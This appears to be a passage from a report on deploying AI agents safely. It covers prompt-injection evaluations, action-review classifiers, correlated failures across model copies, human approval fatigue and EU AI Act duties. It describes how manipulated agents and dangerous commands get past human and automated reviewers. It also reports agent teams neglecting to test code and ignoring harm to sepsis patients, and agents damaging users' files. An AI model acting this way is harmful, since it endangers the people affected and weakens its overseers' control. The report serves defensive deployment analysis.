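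A learned reviewer can still be useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested it with artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another outside evaluation, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The evaluators had also developed the attacks against an older model, so the evaluation did not test an attacker who adapts to the reviewer.

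### Copies of one model

A company's clerks differ in experience, habits and mood. In the hospital phishing trial described earlier, the most convincing email fooled about 31% of staff, and any of the others could have reported it. Copies of an AI agent, however, have the same parameters. Their answers vary somewhat because the model's output is partly random, but a document that reliably misleads one copy will mislead nearly all of them, at every company that uses the same model with similar instructions.

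People also sometimes fail together, for example when they have learned the same outdated rule or see the same perfect forgery. One advantage of identical copies is that once a developer finds a remedy, it can update every copy at once, whereas the hospital's phishing training hardly helped its staff.

Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on hiring. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm picked one of the available models at random, about 20% got none. Some of this agreement was justified because the firms all had the same job description, and human recruiters would also agree about some applicants. But few firms will interview an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low.

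A similar problem can arise inside one company. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents propose portfolios by different methods. It warns that if all the agents run on the same model, their apparent variety may amount to "a single hidden bet". It recommends mixing models from several developers and adding conventional software whose results do not depend on a language model. Gorbett and colleagues' measurements suggest that the conventional software will help more than mixing models.

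### Agents that check one another

Agents may also fail to catch mistakes because none of them treats the whole job as its responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers had deliberately made it impossible to meet both goals, since catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

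The teams gave more weight to cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 35 to 36 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the others. A company therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

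Srinivasan and colleagues then required another agent to approve each piece of work. They tried reviews by dedicated reviewers, by fellow programmers, and by the manager, and repeated all three with instructions to focus on safety. None of these reliably closed the gap. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although the link was weaker for the news task.

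In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent was responsible for meeting them and allowed to change anyone's work. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. A similar arrangement also worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals. The experiments involved no attacker, so they don't show whether such an agent would withstand planted text that also misleads its colleagues. They do suggest that a company should have one reviewer check the whole job, because several reviewers who each see a part may all assume that the rest is fine.

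### People who approve agents' actions

Human reviewers bring different knowledge, but they often miss agents' mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not reveal, and the participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but people with more experience with agents did no better than those with less.

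Participants who fixed the mistake spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, but they fit the idea that each good result makes the next check seem less necessary.

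Manipulated agents are even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with secretly manipulated agents in settings such as hiring, health care and software development. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Like most people who use an agent at work, they had not been told to look for an attack.

The largest experiment on approval comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

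Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Still, the counts show that a tired person adds little to a good automatic reviewer. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, so those commands were evidently hard for people too. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

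Real users approve 97% of requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, and people may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous. But users at least read the plans, and they tend to stop reading requests when they receive too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking.

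More review can therefore make an agent less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. Anthropic's rates give a rough idea of the effect. A person who sees 500 requests in one session would catch about 6% of the dangerous ones. Suppose software instead forwards only 40 of the 500 requests, including 60% of the dangerous ones. A fresh reviewer who catches 17% of those would stop about 10% of all the dangerous requests, with less than a tenth of the work. That is still far too low for a hospital or a bank, so the software has to block some actions itself.

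Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Living with vulnerable models

OpenAI and the NCSC both expect prompt injection to remain a risk, but they emphasise different responses. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, much like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company trains a model to find new attacks on its browser agent, then trains the agent to resist them, and expects this cycle to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly. It also advises users to limit which accounts the agent can reach, give it narrow tasks and read its confirmation requests carefully, though the experiments on human approval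 suggest that the last of these is the hardest to do.

The NCSC puts more weight on design. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI sells agents and the NCSC does not, which may partly explain the difference, but their advice is compatible because a company can buy the most resistant model and also deny it access to the bank account.

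Many plans for making advanced AI safe use one model to train or supervise another. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that if the supervising model has weaknesses, training may reward the other model for exploiting them, even without an outside attacker. FAR.AI therefore favours methods that still work when every model can be fooled. In 2023, its researchers gave personal estimates of a 35% probability that AI systems would never be made robust enough to prevent catastrophic exploitation, and a 20% probability that this would be achieved before AI transformed society.

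Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies don't need robust models, because attacks are rare and other safeguards are often cheaper. They assume that attacks always succeed against an ordinary model, and that a robust model is wrong equally often with and without an attack. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy without attacks and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is less than p × A below A. For example, if A is 95% and p is 1%, the robust model's accuracy must be less than 0.95 percentage points below the ordinary model's.

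As Raff and colleagues acknowledge, mistakes caused by an attacker can cost far more than others. If they cost k times as much, the same model gives a maximum loss of accuracy of

kpA / (1 − p + kp).

If a forged payment costs €50,000 and an ordinary mistake costs €250, k is 200. When 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, the robust system can lose up to 1.9 points of accuracy and still be the better choice. When 1 in 100 is an attack, it can lose up to 64 points. The argument against robust models therefore depends on attacks staying rare. Even if attacks become common, the company may not need a robust model, because a €10 call to the supplier may prevent the same loss.

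### Five questions before deployment

A company can take these points in order. A reassuring answer early on makes the later questions less pressing.

1. **Who can write to what the agent reads?** If only trusted staff can, the company has to worry mainly about ordinary mistakes. If strangers can, it should assume that some of them will try to manipulate the agent.
2. **What can the agent do?** The relevant limit is what its tools permit, since a manipulated agent may ignore its instructions.
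3. **What can the company undo?** It can correct a draft at any time, but it may never recover a payment or a disclosed secret. A waiting period can make some actions reversible.
4. **What does someone check, and with what information?** A check is worth most when it uses a source that neither the agent nor an attacker controls.
5. **Who pays when all of this fails?** The loss may fall on the company, its client, its insurer or the developer of the model, and people who never agreed to the risk may suffer harm that money can't repair.

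The table applies the questions to an accounting firm whose agent sorts clients' receipts into categories, and to a hospital that wants an agent to order medication.

| Question | Sorting receipts | Ordering medication |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write? | Shops and the client's staff | Patients, outside clinics and laboratories |
| What can it do? | Enter a category in a draft ledger | Have a drug given to a patient |
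| What can be undone? | Everything until the firm files the accounts | Often nothing once the patient has taken the drug |
| What gets checked? | Large amounts and a small sample | Every order, by software and a doctor |
| Who pays? | The firm, mostly in staff time | The patient first, then the hospital |

Suppose the accounting agent handles 2,000 receipts a month and gets 1% wrong. Correcting these 20 mistakes at €5 each would cost €100. Spending one minute checking each receipt would take 33 hours and cost €1,000 at €30 an hour. An employee might still try to pass off a private purchase as a business expense, so software should send all large amounts to an accountant. With that precaution, the firm can deploy the agent even though it will sometimes fail.

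Suppose the hospital's agent writes 20,000 orders a year and 0.1% of them, or 20, are dangerous. A doctor who catches 39%, as the programmers did, leaves about 12. The hospital then adds software that checks each order against the hospital's records of allergies and safe doses and stops 80% of dangerous orders. If the doctor and the software miss orders independently, between two and three remain. If the doctor catches only orders the software would have stopped anyway, four remain.

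Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how many dangerous orders doctors write without the agent. If they write ten a year, refusing to deploy it would also harm patients. But the calculation leaves out attackers, and a forged test result could get past both checks. The hospital might begin by letting the agent draft orders only from the hospital's own records. For orders that depend on outside documents, a doctor could decide on the treatment before seeing the agent's suggestion. If the risk is still too high with either arrangement, the hospital should follow the NCSC's advice and not use a language model for the task.

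Shared failures matter most when deciding who pays for losses. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing €50,000 because someone tricks their AI agent, so the expected total loss is €50,000 a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that more than five companies lose money in the same year is about 0.06%. If all the companies use the same agent and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the expected total is the same, but there is a 0.1% chance each year of losing €50 million at once. An insurer that covers many of these companies can't then use premiums from those without losses to cover the rest. It would need either much larger reserves or a limit on how many of its customers use the same model.

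### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that use adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Article 14 adds that the people who oversee such a system must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness may not be enough, since Li and colleagues found that people who knew about the risks often did not act on that knowledge.

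These duties do not apply yet. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, so many agents that would rank job applicants or judge loan applications are covered. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies. An agent that only pays invoices would probably belong to neither group.

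In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed the problem. Bastounis and colleagues make a mathematical version of this complaint, objecting that unquantified rules on reliability ignore the inevitability results. Their objection has some force against the general robustness requirement, because Article 15 gives no perturbation size, number of attempts or acceptable success rate. A provider can't tell from the text whether a system would pass if an attacker broke 1% of scenarios in 100 attempts.

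But Article 15 requires appropriate measures to prevent, detect and control attacks, not a system that never fails. Even if a theorem showed that every model can be fooled, deployers could still use a spending limit, a list of approved accounts or a doctor's decision as a safeguard. A standard that specified the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the highest acceptable success rate would answer most of the objection, and companies can already write such terms into their contracts with suppliers of agents.
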